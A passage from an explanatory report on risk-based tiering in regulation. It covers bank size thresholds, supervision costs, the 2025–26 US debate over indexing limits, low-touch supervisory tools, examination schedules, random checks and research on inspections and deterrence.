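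A better test became possible when regulators replaced the $50 billion limit with limits of $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion from 2020. Siedlarek and Wang, in the Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026), used data from 2016 to 2023 to see whether the bunching moved too. Before the change, about 75 per cent of observations between $40 billion and $60 billion were below $50 billion. Afterwards the bunching eased, and banks grew past $50 billion about twice as often. New bunching appeared below $100 billion, mostly around $90 billion, with weaker bunching below $250 billion.

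The limits probably caused the bunching, because it faded where regulators removed a limit and appeared where they added one. The doubling in growth past $50 billion is weaker evidence, since pandemic deposits and inflation made many banks larger after 2020. The new limits did not stop growth altogether, as five banks grew past $100 billion after the change, compared with four before it.

Simple counts are weaker evidence, because there are more small banks than large ones and we would expect somewhat more banks just below almost any size. Labonte and Perkins found 160 banks within 5 per cent below one of several limits at the end of 2020, and 128 within 5 per cent above.

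Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti, in *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry*, found that banks approaching $10 billion in assets slowed their growth, mainly by taking in fewer new deposits. As they crossed the limit they grew faster, mainly by buying other banks. This would make sense if much of the cost of crossing is fixed, because a bank with $15 billion in assets can spread that cost over more assets than one with $10.1 billion. The limit may therefore encourage mergers that would not otherwise happen.

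Customers are affected too. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, found that banks just below the limits increased their lending more slowly and charged higher interest rates.

Bunching doesn't prove that the banks above a limit are over-classified. A bank considers what closer supervision would cost its owners, but it doesn't bear all the losses its failure would impose on the deposit insurance fund, other banks and local borrowers. It may therefore avoid supervision whose benefits to society would be well above its cost. Morgan and Yang also suggest that discouraging growth could be useful where very large banks endanger the financial system. They cite Jeremy Stein, a former Federal Reserve governor, who compared capital requirements that rise with a bank's size to a progressive tax on size. This argument has some force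 at $250 billion but very little at $10 billion, because nobody considers a $10 billion bank a threat to the whole system.

### Putting a price on a higher tier

How much growth banks give up to stay below a limit indicates how much they would pay to avoid the next tier. *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2022) uses this to estimate the cost of regulation. In the model, regulation works like a tax on profits that jumps at $10 billion and again at $50 billion. A bank that would otherwise be slightly above a limit shrinks to avoid the higher tax, while a much larger bank accepts it because shrinking would cost more. A larger jump in the tax leads more banks to stay just below the limit.

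They estimated a tax of 0.41 per cent of profits at $10 billion and a further 0.11 per cent at $50 billion. A bank with $50 billion in assets typically earned about 1.6 per cent of that, or $800 million, a year, so its total annual cost was about $4.16 million, or the salaries of 52 compliance officers. A bank just above $10 billion would pay about $0.66 million. They found no cost at the same limits before the Act, or afterwards at round numbers with no legal significance. Estimates based on surveys of banks are usually much higher, but banks have a reason to exaggerate when lobbying for lighter rules.

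However, the bunching estimate may be too low. Morgan and Yang cite a Federal Reserve study which found that the cap on debit card fees alone cost banks with more than $10 billion in assets a total of about $10 billion a year. For that to be only 0.41 per cent of their profits, these banks would have to earn more than $2.4 trillion a year. The firms in the Federal Reserve's three higher portfolios held $30.8 trillion in assets at the end of 2025, and a 1.6 per cent return on that is only about $490 billion. Perhaps the largest banks lose far more from the cap than banks near the limit do, or many banks can't control their size well enough to stay below the limit.

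Because of the fee cap, these estimates also can't simply replace C in the formula. The cap gives banks a strong reason to stay small, but much of the money it takes from them goes to shops and perhaps their customers, so it is mostly not a loss to society. The cap is also a legal duty, and a regulator could supervise a bank more closely without imposing it. The estimates therefore combine the cost of tiered duties with the cost of tiered attention.

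The survey that Hampton cited suggests that compliance is a heavier burden for small firms, which is a good reason to keep them out of a demanding tier. But Alvero and colleagues estimate that the wider damage from the Dodd-Frank limits was modest, equivalent to a 0.02 per cent tax on the output of firms that depend on bank loans. In their simulations, the largest banks gain market share despite facing the strictest rules, because mid-sized banks hold back their growth and fewer small banks open.

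Close supervision doesn't always reduce lending, either. In *The Death of a Regulator*, Granja and Leuz examined what happened after the government abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had supervised savings banks, and stricter supervisors took over. The affected banks increased their small business lending by roughly 10 per cent on average. The increase was concentrated in well-capitalised banks, especially those that changed their management practices. This doesn't contradict the evidence of slower growth near the size limits, since the savings banks could not escape their new supervisors by staying small. But some firms placed in too high a tier may benefit from the closer supervision. The savings banks' previous supervisor had been more lenient, so a bank that is already well run would probably gain less.

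Over-classification also takes examiners away from other firms. In the earlier example of 1,000 firms, 95 safe ones were in the high tier. If the regulator could identify them and move them to the low tier, every firm there would get about 11 days of attention instead of just under six.

Something like the reverse happened in the United States after 2008. Slides from the New York Fed on a study of Federal Reserve examiners' hours show that banking groups with at least $10 billion in assets received about 92 per cent more hours than before, allowing for other factors, while smaller ones received about 17 per cent fewer. When other banks in the same Federal Reserve district were in trouble, examiners took time from small banks but not significantly from large ones. Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2022), in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, estimated that the shift of hours to larger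 banks after 2008 raised risk on average across all banks. By that estimate, the extra attention to large banks increased risk elsewhere, which no estimate of the large banks' own compliance spending would include. The large banks were not necessarily over-classified, though, because preventing one very large failure may be worth a higher risk of several small ones.

### Size limits and judgement

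Most of these problems arise because a size limit uses one number to stand for several. The formula can be rearranged to give the loss above which close supervision is worthwhile:

L* = C ÷ (p × r)

With the same illustrative figures for C and r, a firm with a 1 per cent chance of failure needs close supervision if its failure would cost more than £160 million. For a firm with a 4 per cent chance, the threshold is £40 million. If losses rise with size, a single size limit is right only if all firms are about equally likely to fail and supervisors can help each of them about as much.

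That is doubtful in banking. Marsh (2025), in *How Should Bank Supervision and Regulation Be Tailored?*, warns that small banks may be more likely to fail because they often lend in one region or to one industry. When oil prices fell sharply in the 1980s, many small banks in the energy-producing south-western states failed. Labonte and Perkins report that 438 of the 507 banks that failed from 2008 to 2014 had less than $1 billion in assets, although most banks are small.

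Size limits still have advantages. A bank knows which side of the limit it is on without asking its supervisor, and can use its accounts to prove a supervisor's mistake. The supervisor doesn't need to investigate a bank before choosing its tier. Labonte and Perkins add that a complicated test might give banks more ways to manoeuvre than a simple one, since they could adjust whichever measure was easiest to change.

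A judgement-based tier can take account of a weak board or an unusual business, and a firm can't escape it just by keeping its assets at $9.9 billion. But the firm may struggle to predict its tier or challenge a decision that rests on an official's opinion of its managers. Marsh notes that more precise definitions can require new data and long discussions between banks and supervisors, who may still disagree. More data won't necessarily produce an obvious dividing line. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Systemic Risk Regulation* (2017) explains that regulators score the world's largest banks on 12 indicators, including complexity and links with other banks. Yet there is no clear score at which a bank becomes a danger to the whole system.

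Marsh compared two definitions of a community bank to see how much a more precise definition helps. One covers any bank with less than $10 billion in assets. The other, which the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation uses for research, also considers a bank's business and where it operates. The two definitions differed by about 2,000 banks in the 1980s, but the gap has since narrowed to 204. He concludes that asset limits, despite their drawbacks, may be the best compromise.

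Most of the small gap consists of specialised banks that the more precise definition excludes. The Federal Reserve's scoring models handle unusual banks worst, so a simple limit may classify nearly every bank correctly and still miss some of the few that need attention. Comparing totals can also hide errors that cancel out. At the end of 2020, the research definition counted ten banks with more than $10 billion as community banks, including one with almost $23 billion.

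A regulator can also combine the two approaches. Labonte and Perkins suggest exempting a bank above $10 billion if it does little trading and has plenty of capital, so that a cautious bank has less reason to stop growing. American regulators can already deny a simpler capital test to a small bank they consider too risky. These exceptions make a size limit more accurate for both large and small banks, but each one requires someone to examine the bank.

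### The American debate over raising the limits

A fixed dollar limit becomes stricter as prices rise. With inflation of 3 per cent a year, a $10 billion limit will, after 15 years, apply to banks with assets worth only $6.4 billion at the original prices. In 2025 and 2026 this problem became part of a wider American debate about how much supervision smaller banks need.

Michelle Bowman, who became the Federal Reserve's Vice Chair for Supervision in June 2025, has led the push for higher limits. In her January speech *Modernizing supervision and regulation*, Bowman (2026) said that stable banks that had become no riskier were crossing the limits simply because the economy had grown. She proposed raising the limits in line with nominal GDP, which reflects inflation and economic growth, and suggested that regulators might also consider a bank's business model and risk. The same day, Republican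 congressmen French Hill and Andy Barr put forward legislation to index asset limits to nominal GDP, according to Banking Dive.

Bowman (2026) connects this with how supervisors spend their time, saying in *Opening Remarks* in February that too many examiners' findings concerned missing documents or attendance at committees, which rarely predict a bank's failure. She blames unfocused supervision for examiners' failure to take Silicon Valley Bank's interest-rate and liquidity risks seriously enough. If she is right, r is low for much of what examiners do, and banks gain little from being in a higher tier. But that is at least as good a reason to improve supervision in the higher tier as to move banks out of it.

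The formula supports indexing in principle. As wages rise, supervision costs more, so the loss needed to justify it should rise too. Wages tend to follow economic growth more closely than they follow prices alone, so nominal GDP is a reasonable index. But indexing can't show whether the original limit was right, and the indexed limit depends heavily on the starting date. If nominal GDP grew by 5 per cent a year, a limit set at $10 billion would be nearly $21 billion after 15 years. On Labonte and Perkins's figures for the end of 2020, doubling the limit to $20 billion would have moved 55 of the 151 banks above $10 billion into the tier below.

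Critics reply that lighter oversight lets risk build up unnoticed. American Banker's *Bowman details regulatory relief agenda for community banks* mentions this concern without naming the critics. The Congressional Research Service's *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks* (2019) describes similar objections to Congress's 2018 decision to raise the threshold for stricter regulation of large banks. Opponents then feared that the added risk would outweigh any benefit to society, because most of the savings would go to the banks. Silicon Valley Bank's failure in 2023 gave them an example, though Bowman draws a different lesson from it.

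Kandrac and Schlusche's results support the critics' main point, since banks that lost supervision took more risks and more of them failed. But in that case oversight fell across whole areas, whatever condition the institutions were in. Moving only well-run banks to a lower tier could do much less harm. A higher size limit, however, moves down every bank below the new figure, whether or not it is well run, including fast-growing and unusual ones, unless regulators adopt the tests of business model and risk that Bowman has also suggested.

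By mid-2026 the Federal Reserve had eased some rules for small banks but had not finished changing the limits. Its *Regulatory Developments* (2026), which covers late November 2025 to 19 May 2026, lists a cut from 9 to 8 per cent in the capital ratio that community banks must meet to use simpler rules, but no rule to index the limits. *US Fed updating regulatory, supervisory thresholds, Bowman says* (Roland, 2026) reports that Bowman, in testimony prepared for 4 June, said the Federal Reserve was updating its limits to account for growth and inflation. Only Congress can change limits set by statute, and Bowman (2026) told the Senate banking committee in February that she supported raising them.

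Staffing may matter as much as the limits. American Banker reports that the Federal Reserve planned to cut its supervision and regulation division by 30 per cent by the end of 2026. If higher limits free examiners to spend more time at dangerous banks, the case for raising the limits is strong. If those examiners leave instead, the banks released from stricter supervision still save on compliance, but dangerous banks get no extra attention, and the Federal Reserve has fewer people to judge which banks are risky for reasons other than size.

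## Supervising low-risk firms from a distance

A regulator has only a few days a year for each firm in the bottom tier, so it relies heavily on remote monitoring, which means supervising firms through reports and data without visiting or questioning them. Many regulators also set a contact floor, a minimum level of supervision for firms in every tier, such as one visit every three years. These arrangements have to alert the regulator when a firm no longer belongs in the low tier and give firms a reason to behave well when the regulator isn't watching.

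### The tools, from lightest to heaviest

Black and Baldwin list 22 tools that regulators use for low-risk sites. The main ones appear below, roughly in order of how much work they require from officials.

| Tool | What the regulator can learn | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Almost nothing | Who carries out the activity, and any change in how they do it |
| Registration | Who the firms are and where they operate | How they behave, and firms that never register |
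| Standard reports | Size, growth and other facts that firms record | False figures, and weak controls that have not yet caused losses |
| Automated data checks | Sudden changes, and firms that differ from their peers | Problems that leave no trace in the data |
| Self-assessment | Whether a firm knows the rules and claims to follow them | Faults that the firm hides or doesn't understand |
| Third-party audit | Conditions on site, as an outsider sees them | Faults outside the auditor's checklist |
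| Complaints and whistleblowers | Visible harm, and misconduct that staff know about | Harm that nobody notices or can trace |
| Review of one theme across a sample of firms | How common a particular problem is | Other problems at the same firms |
| Random checks | How often firms in the tier are riskier than their scores suggest | Most of the misplaced firms |

An exemption suits an activity that can't do serious harm however badly a firm carries it out. The regulator still has to look for firms that claim the exemption without qualifying for it. Scotland uses a slightly stricter arrangement for minor risks to water, in which operators must follow general rules but need not notify the regulator. General rules are easier to change than thousands of individual licences. But this arrangement rules out several other tools, such as self-assessments, because the regulator can't request one from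 a firm it doesn't know about. Often the legislature has already decided that the regulator must license even trivial activities.

Regulators can check firms against data that the firms don't report themselves. Environmental agencies sample rivers downstream of farms, and fisheries regulators compare sales at fish markets with what boats may legally catch. A firm can't falsify such evidence as easily as its own return. But pollution in a river doesn't show which of the farms upstream caused it.

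Self-assessment works best when firms might be inspected. In the American Environmental Results Program, small businesses certify their own compliance and officials inspect some of them, chosen partly at random. Black and Baldwin report that this combination improved compliance in several states, but the result does not show that self-assessment works alone.

The Environment Agency tried third-party audits of pig and poultry farms in England and Wales. In 2010 it began using reports from companies that already inspected farms annually for supermarkets, and cut its own visits from two a year to one every three years. Officials thought the scheme was working well, though it was still new. The agency did not exclude large farms, because good management could keep their net risk low. The scheme therefore admits farms that are low-risk only while their controls work, so its success depends heavily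 on whether the auditors test those controls.

Complaints are useful for obvious pollution, such as the purple water in Black and Baldwin's example, but nearly useless for pollution that seeps from many fields at once. A themed review can find that kind of problem, but it can also narrow an inspector's attention. After Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) began to organise inspections by topic in 2002, auditors found inspectors unsure what to do about dangers outside the topic they had come to check.

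When visits stop, firms lose advice as well as scrutiny. The HSE had so few inspectors that the average firm could expect a visit once every 14.5 years, so it looked for other ways to reach small businesses, such as arranging a storyline about a fatal tractor accident in *The Archers*, a BBC radio soap opera set on a farm. Campaigns like this can reach thousands of people whom inspectors will never meet. However, officers in Black and Baldwin's survey said general information did little to improve compliance, and rated direct advice and assistance much more highly.

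### Matching the tools to the firm

Black and Baldwin designed a matrix called GRID (Good Regulatory Intervention Design) to help regulators choose among these tools. The columns are the four types of low risk described earlier. The rows sort firms by whether they want to comply and whether they have the knowledge, money and organisation to do so. Each combination has a suggested intensity of intervention, relative to other low-risk firms.

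| Firm | Inherent, stable | Net, stable | Inherent, may change or accumulate | Net, may change or accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing and able | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Willing but less able | Low | Low | Medium-low | Medium-low |
| Less willing but able | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Less willing and less able | Medium | Medium | High | High |

The regulator then chooses suitable tools for each cell. A willing firm that doesn't understand its duties may need an advice visit, which would be wasted on a firm that understands its duties but ignores them. Firms that are neither willing nor able are in the bottom row because they would still be unable to comply even if they were persuaded to.

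A firm's attitude affects the suggested intensity more than its type of risk does, and in the top row the type of risk makes no difference. This is a problem for firms that depend on good management. The chemical store from the earlier example, with its one experienced manager, would get low intensity. If a careless manager took over, the store would belong in a cell marked high, but a regulator that rarely checked on it might not find out.

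The regulator also needs to judge each firm's attitude, but it has little contact with low-tier firms. Black and Baldwin suggest classifying whole sectors, then letting field officers make exceptions if they can justify them. This takes few resources, but a badly run firm in a well-behaved sector will be misclassified at first.

Officials tested GRID on septic tanks, of which there were more than 350,000 in England and Wales. A single tank can do little harm, but the officials judged that tanks as a group were a net risk that may change or accumulate. They also judged that owners had little interest in their tanks ("out of sight, out of mind") and little expertise. That put tanks in the bottom right cell, which called for high-intensity supervision. There were too many tanks to visit regularly, so the officials preferred to sample the water first and investigate where it was polluted. They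 would combine this with self-certification, a few random checks, publicity through parish councils and better tank design. Officials who took part in the project thought GRID would be useful for planning, but this exercise did not test whether it reduces pollution.

### Fewer fixed examinations at American banks

American bank supervisors have recently reduced the examination work they require at smaller banks. Since 1 January 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises banks with national charters, has required no fixed examination work at community banks beyond what statutes and regulations demand. The OCC defines community banks as those with up to $30 billion in assets, three times the Federal Reserve's limit.

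The OCC's *Examinations* (Bulletin 2025-24, 2025) keeps the minimum examination frequency, because the law requires a full on-site examination of every bank every 12 to 18 months, but it gives examiners more discretion over what they review. Examiners previously had to assess the risk of discriminatory lending in every cycle, test transactions for flood insurance at least once every three cycles, and review active users of derivatives every year. Now they decide whether a bank's size, complexity and risk justify this work. The OCC also dropped its standard requirement that examiners follow up known violations and other serious findings every quarter, and they will instead do so "at appropriate times".

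Between examinations, the OCC wants examiners to rely more on quarterly monitoring. Examiners analyse financial indicators off-site and talk to managers about growth and changes in staff and risk controls, so an examiner who sees lending jump can ask why. They will also use the bank's own audits and reports once they have judged them reliable.

The change could spare examiners hours of fixed testing at banks that show no sign of trouble. But fixed tests produce evidence about banks that nobody suspects, while examiners mostly use risk-based tests where they already expect a problem. If examiners stop testing flood insurance at banks that look sound, they will learn less about whether those banks are sound. The OCC is also reconsidering two sets of data it collects from community banks, on money laundering and interest-rate risk. If it drops them without a replacement, examiners will have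 less data just as they come to depend on it more.

In May, the OCC (2026) reported that it had given its staff discretion over how often to examine banks under the Community Reinvestment Act, which requires the OCC to assess how well a bank meets the credit needs of its whole community, including poorer neighbourhoods. For information technology and cybersecurity, it now requires examiners to use a guide that narrows the examination, instead of letting them choose whether to do less.

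The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) has made longer gaps official policy. It supervises about 2,755 state-chartered banks, according to the FDIC's *Consumer Compliance Supervisory Highlights* (2026). Its consumer examinations check whether banks obey the laws that protect their customers, and are separate from its examinations of financial soundness. The current timetable is in the FDIC's *Examination and Visitation Frequency* (2025), and a marked-up copy from the FDIC shows what it replaced. For banks with good ratings, the main changes are:

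| Bank's assets | Previous schedule | Schedule since November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $350 million | Joint consumer and community lending examination every 60–72 months, with a consumer examination after 30–36 | Joint examination every 66–78 months, with a risk analysis after 33–45 |
| $350 million to $3 billion | Joint examination every 24–36 months | Joint examination every 54–66 months, with a risk analysis after 27–39 |
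| Over $3 billion | Joint examination every 24–36 months | No change |

A well-rated bank with $300 million in assets could previously expect a consumer examination about every three years, but may now wait six and a half. The risk analysis halfway through that period can lead to a visit, but only if examiners have a "sufficient, articulable reason" why the matter can't wait. They are unlikely to have one if the problem would show up only in a sample of loan files they haven't yet seen.

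Banks that have recently improved may wait almost as long. Suppose a $300 million bank gets a poor consumer rating but a satisfactory one for community lending. The FDIC examines its consumer compliance again after 12 months and raises the rating. The next examination is due 66 to 78 months after the original one, so the bank can go five and a half years between examinations. The FDIC used to instruct managers to add an examination in such cases to avoid a long gap, but it has deleted that instruction from its manual. The mid-point analysis may not cover this bank either, since the manual prescribes it for banks that have had no targeted examination during the cycle. Banks that keep getting poor ratings still face examinations every year or two.

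The FDIC's 2025 finding that the banks it supervises generally manage consumer compliance well offers some support for longer gaps between examinations. But the FDIC reached it mostly under the old timetable, when many of those banks expected an examiner within three years.

The FDIC is also reducing its supervision of some larger banks. KPMG's *Financial Services Bank Regulatory Tailoring* quotes FDIC chairman Travis Hill as saying in December 2025 that banks with $10 billion to $30 billion in assets would have fewer reviews and fewer dedicated examiners than banks under continuous examination, but would still get more attention than smaller banks.

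### How much random checks can find

Neither the OCC's bulletin nor the FDIC's timetable provides for examining banks chosen at random. Random checks don't depend on a score or on anyone's suspicion, so they can reach a firm that every other tool has missed. A regulator would have to work out how many it needs.

In the earlier example, ten high-risk firms were hidden among the 865 in the low tier. If the regulator checks n of these firms at random, the chance that it misses all ten is approximately

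(1 − n ÷ 865)^10.

If 10 of the 865 firms are high-risk, 50 checks have about a 45 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. The average number found is 50 × 10 ÷ 865, or about 0.6.

| Random checks | Chance of finding at least one | Average number found, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45% | 0.6 |
| 100 | 71% | 1.2 |
| 223 | 95% | 2.6 |
| 433 | 99.9% | 5.0 |

Even if the regulator checks 223 firms, a quarter of the tier, it typically finds two or three of the ten and leaves the rest in the tier. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding all ten, it would have to check 861 of the 865 firms.

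These figures assume that inspectors always recognise a high-risk firm. If they recognise only 60 per cent of the high-risk firms they visit, the chance of finding at least one in 50 checks falls to about 30 per cent. More thorough checks take longer, however. The low tier in the example has 5,100 working days a year, so if each check takes ten days, 50 checks use about a tenth of them and 223 use more than two-fifths.

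Random checks are better at estimating how many firms are in the wrong tier, so they are a useful test of the score. If 223 checks found three high-risk firms, the regulator could estimate that the tier held about 12. A small sample gives only a rough estimate. If 50 checks found one high-risk firm, the estimate for the whole tier would be about 17. If they found none, the tier could still hold almost 50, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence.

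Regulators who want to find particular firms should therefore send most of their inspectors to those flagged by complaints, growth or odd data. If these signals pick out 100 firms that include five of the ten, 50 checks among those 100 would find 2.5 of the five on average, about four times as many as 50 checks across the whole tier. But those checks could not provide a fair estimate for the other 765 firms, so the regulator still needs to choose some firms at random.

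### How less contact changes behaviour

The arithmetic so far treats a firm's risk as fixed, but firms may behave differently once they know that inspectors seldom come. In the simplest economic account, a firm obeys a rule if complying costs less than the penalty it expects for breaking it:

c < p × F

Here c is the yearly cost of complying, p is the chance that the regulator catches a violation that year, and F is the fine. Suppose a safety rule costs a firm £3,000 a year and every inspection detects a violation. If inspections happen every three years, a fine of just over £9,000 makes complying cheaper than violating the rule. With the HSE's average gap of 14.5 years between inspections, the fine would have to exceed £43,500.

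Many firms comply even when fines and inspection rates are too low to satisfy this condition. Some are honest, and others want to protect their reputation. In 1988, the economist Harrington proposed another explanation, which depends on firms moving between tiers. Cason and Gangadharan, in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, describe his model and test it in a laboratory.

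The regulator in Harrington's model has two groups of firms. It rarely inspects the first and imposes small fines there, while the second gets frequent inspections and large fines. If the regulator catches a firm in the lenient group breaking the rules, it moves the firm to the strict group. A firm in the strict group that passes an inspection has some chance of returning. The best policy for a firm depends on its costs:

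- If compliance is cheap, it always complies.
- If compliance is very expensive, it never does.
- In between, it breaks the rules while in the lenient group and complies while in the strict one, in order to get out.

In the experiment, the chance of inspection is 20 per cent in the lenient group and 50 per cent in the strict group, the fines are 50 and 300, and compliance costs 200 a round. The expected fine in the strict group is only 150, so a firm that considers one round at a time will violate. But if passing an inspection gives the firm a 90 per cent chance of returning to the lenient group, it can then violate there at an expected cost of 10 a round. If it discounts future costs by 10 per cent a round, its total expected cost is about 877 when it complies in the strict group, compared with 1,500 when it never complies. The prospect of leaving the strict group can therefore make a firm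 comply when the fine alone would not.

The threat of the strict group doesn't make medium-cost firms comply in the lenient group, which makes this result less reassuring for a regulator's low tier than it may seem. These firms violate in the lenient group, accept the transfer if they are caught, and then comply in the strict group until they can go back. With these figures, they spend 69 per cent of rounds in the lenient group and violate in all of them. That is still better than a single lenient group, in which they would never comply. The model also assumes that every firm knows its chance of inspection, but real firms seldom do.

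Cason and Gangadharan had 114 students play this game for money, choosing in each round whether to comply or violate. When compliance cost 200 and passing an inspection gave a 90 per cent chance of release from the strict group, students violated in 89 per cent of their choices in the lenient group and 37 per cent in the strict one. The model predicted 100 per cent and zero. When the chance of release fell to 10 per cent, violations in the strict group rose to 49 per cent, but the model predicted 100 per cent. The prospect of release therefore influences people, but much less sharply than the model predicts. A model in which people make mistakes, especially when a mistake costs them little, fits the results better than one in which they simply dislike risk.

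The participants were students playing for about $13, so they are an imperfect guide to how companies behave. Cason and Gangadharan also cite field studies of American paper mills and Canadian petroleum storage sites that are consistent with the model. At the petroleum sites, inspections deterred later violations only slightly.

A harsher version of the model adds a third group, for habitual offenders, that firms can never leave. This can greatly reduce violations because firms have much more to lose. But if inspectors sometimes mistake a compliant firm for an offender, every firm eventually ends up in the third group, and the regulator is back to inspecting everyone. A system that uses its top tier as a threat therefore needs a way to move firms back down.

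Regulators who visit rarely can also check a firm's conduct over earlier years. In an earlier tax experiment that Cason and Gangadharan describe, people complied more when auditors who caught them could check previous years than when they faced extra audits in the future. Bank examiners can similarly review old loan files, but a pollution inspector can't measure last year's discharge.

*Residual Deterrence* (Dilmé and Garrett, 2017) cites evidence that paper mills committed fewer water pollution violations after the regulator fined other mills nearby. In the paper's own model, fewer firms offend after a conviction because they believe inspectors are active. If no more convictions follow, firms gradually conclude that the inspectors have gone, and offending returns to its old level. By the same reasoning, a regulator that withdraws inspectors from its low-risk tier may see little change at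 first, because firms still expect a visit. Good results in the first year or two would be weak evidence that the withdrawal was safe.

### Firms that make themselves hard to inspect

A firm can also respond to inspections by hiding its violations. Heyes describes several ways to do this in *Environmental Enforcement When 'Inspectability' Is Endogenous*. A factory can buy the land around it, so that officials outside the fence have to measure its emissions from further away. It can choose equipment that is harder to check, or go to court to limit how inspectors gather evidence. It can also build clean sections solely to pass inspections.

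Suppose a plant has 20 legal outlets and one illegal one, and an inspector tests five at random. The chance of finding the illegal outlet is 5 in 21, or 24 per cent. If the firm adds 21 clean dummy outlets, the chance falls to 12 per cent. An inspector who tests every outlet will find the illegal one however many dummies the firm adds.

Heyes builds a model around this difference. More frequent inspections make hiding more valuable, because the firm has to pass more of them. A firm that has invested in hiding has less reason to prevent violations, so more frequent but superficial inspections can sometimes leave the environment worse off. Higher fines can have the same effect. More thorough inspections make hiding less valuable, which encourages prevention. He concludes that regulators should favour fewer, more thorough inspections than earlier theory recommended, especially in industries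 where firms can easily choose how visible their operations are.

His result depends on how cheaply firms can hide, and he supports it with examples instead of measurements. If he is right, the harm may take years to appear, because a firm may have to wait until it replaces its plant to make itself harder to inspect. His argument partly supports long gaps between examinations, but only if each examination becomes more thorough. The OCC has given its examiners discretion to do less during each visit, and the FDIC's timetable lengthens the gaps without requiring more thorough examinations.

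### Evidence from workplace inspections

The best-known evidence that random inspections can reduce harm comes from California. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces chosen at random for a safety inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others (95 per cent confidence interval 2.1 to 17.7 per cent). The cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent, with a very wide interval of about 8 to 51 per cent. The study found no sign that inspections reduced employment, sales, credit ratings or a firm's chance of survival.

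The study was not quite a randomised trial. As the Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* explains, the researchers did not have the original list from which officials drew the random sample, so they built a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and other features. Inspectors also had some discretion over whether to visit a selected firm. The two groups had similar injury trends beforehand, which makes the comparison more credible, and the department rated the evidence of cause and effect as moderate.

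The same three researchers later studied a real lottery, which the federal workplace safety agency used from 2001 to 2010 to choose which dangerous workplaces to inspect. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* summarises the results for 13,251 workplaces. Those selected had 3 per cent fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, averaged over the year of the inspection and the next three. Only about 80 per cent of them were inspected, so the estimated effect of an inspection was larger, at 4 per cent, or 0.8 fewer serious injuries. This estimate narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.07). It may also be too low, because within the following three years inspectors visited 24 per cent of the workplaces that had not been selected.

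The federal study is larger and truly randomised, so its smaller figure deserves more weight. Levine (2012) told Congress, based on the California results, that inspections save employers billions of dollars a year. The later federal study gives reason to doubt that the savings are so large.

Both studies also covered dangerous workplaces. The Californian firms were in high-injury industries, and the federal programme targeted workplaces with two to four times the national injury rate. A federal inspection cost the agency about $3,400 and prevented 0.8 injuries, or $4,250 per injury prevented. If an inspection had the same 4 per cent effect at a workplace with a tenth as many injuries, it would prevent only 0.08 injuries, at $42,500 each. An inspection in the low tier can therefore reduce injuries by the same percentage and still be a poor use of an inspector's time.

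The research mentioned earlier, which found little harm from longer gaps between inspections, includes work by Ko, Mendeloff and Gray (2010) on American workplaces. These findings don't necessarily conflict with the Californian ones. If the benefit of a visit lasts several years, as some evidence in the federal study suggests, a regulator that goes from visiting every two years to every three will lose very little. It could lose much more by visiting only every 14 years or stopping altogether.

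A result from factories may also not apply to banks. A machine guard usually stays in place once a firm has fitted it, but a bank can start a new kind of lending within months. The savings institutions that Kandrac and Schlusche studied took more risks after losing supervision. That cut in supervision was much deeper than the one the OCC and FDIC have made, and it concerned financial soundness, not consumer protection. But with up to six and a half years between consumer examinations, a small bank could start and stop selling a harmful product before an examiner looks at it.

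## Checking the tiers and moving firms between them

A firm keeps its good rating until an examiner returns, even if the firm has changed in the meantime, so a low-risk tier can look safe when it isn't. To check, the regulator has to inspect some firms in that tier it has no reason to suspect. It also needs rules for moving a firm once it learns that the firm is in the wrong tier.

### Why the low tier looks safe

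In the earlier example of 1,000 firms, the score put 40 of the 50 high-risk firms in the high tier and left ten in the low tier. If the regulator inspects every firm in the high tier and none in the low tier, it will find 40 high-risk firms, all in the high tier, and the score will appear from its records to miss none. The score would also appear to miss none if it had put only 20 of the 50 in the high tier.

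Using those records to improve the score can make matters worse. Suppose most of the ten missed firms have recently changed managers, which the score ignores. Analysts will have results only for the 135 inspected firms, and if few of those changed managers, the analysts won't notice the pattern. They will get better at ranking firms that the regulator already watches. Inspectors will then visit similar firms and find more problems there, which will seem to confirm that the regulator is looking in the right place.

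The number of problems on record also depends on how hard officials look. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees power reactors in the United States, separates minor faults that its inspectors found from "self-revealed" ones, which came to light when they affected the plant. The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) reports that inspectors' findings fell much more steeply than self-revealed ones from 2015 to 2020, then rose more steeply until 2024. New guidance on which faults to record explains part of the fall, and the low point came when the pandemic disrupted inspections. The inspectors' counts therefore depended partly on how inspections were carried out and recorded. Any regulator can make this comparison with little extra work. If inspectors report fewer faults but accidents and breakdowns continue at the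 same rate, the firms have probably not improved.

### What random checks cost

Random checks correct for this blind spot. As the earlier arithmetic showed, they find few misplaced firms but give a fair estimate of how many there are.

Random checks also use up inspections that could have gone to known risks. Suppose the regulator can make 100 thorough inspections a year. If it uses them all on the high tier, where 40 of the 135 firms are dangerous, it will find about 30 dangerous firms. If it sets aside 20 for firms chosen at random from the low tier, it will find about 24 in total. To make up the loss, the regulator would have to learn enough from the random checks to raise the success rate of the other 80 inspections from 30 to 37 per cent.

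A regulator that makes twenty checks a year won't learn much if it records only whether each firm is dangerous, because it would find one of the ten hidden firms about once every four years. It will learn faster if inspectors grade each firm or count its faults, since every visit then adds information. It should also hide each firm's risk score from the inspectors, who might otherwise look harder at a firm they expect to be bad.

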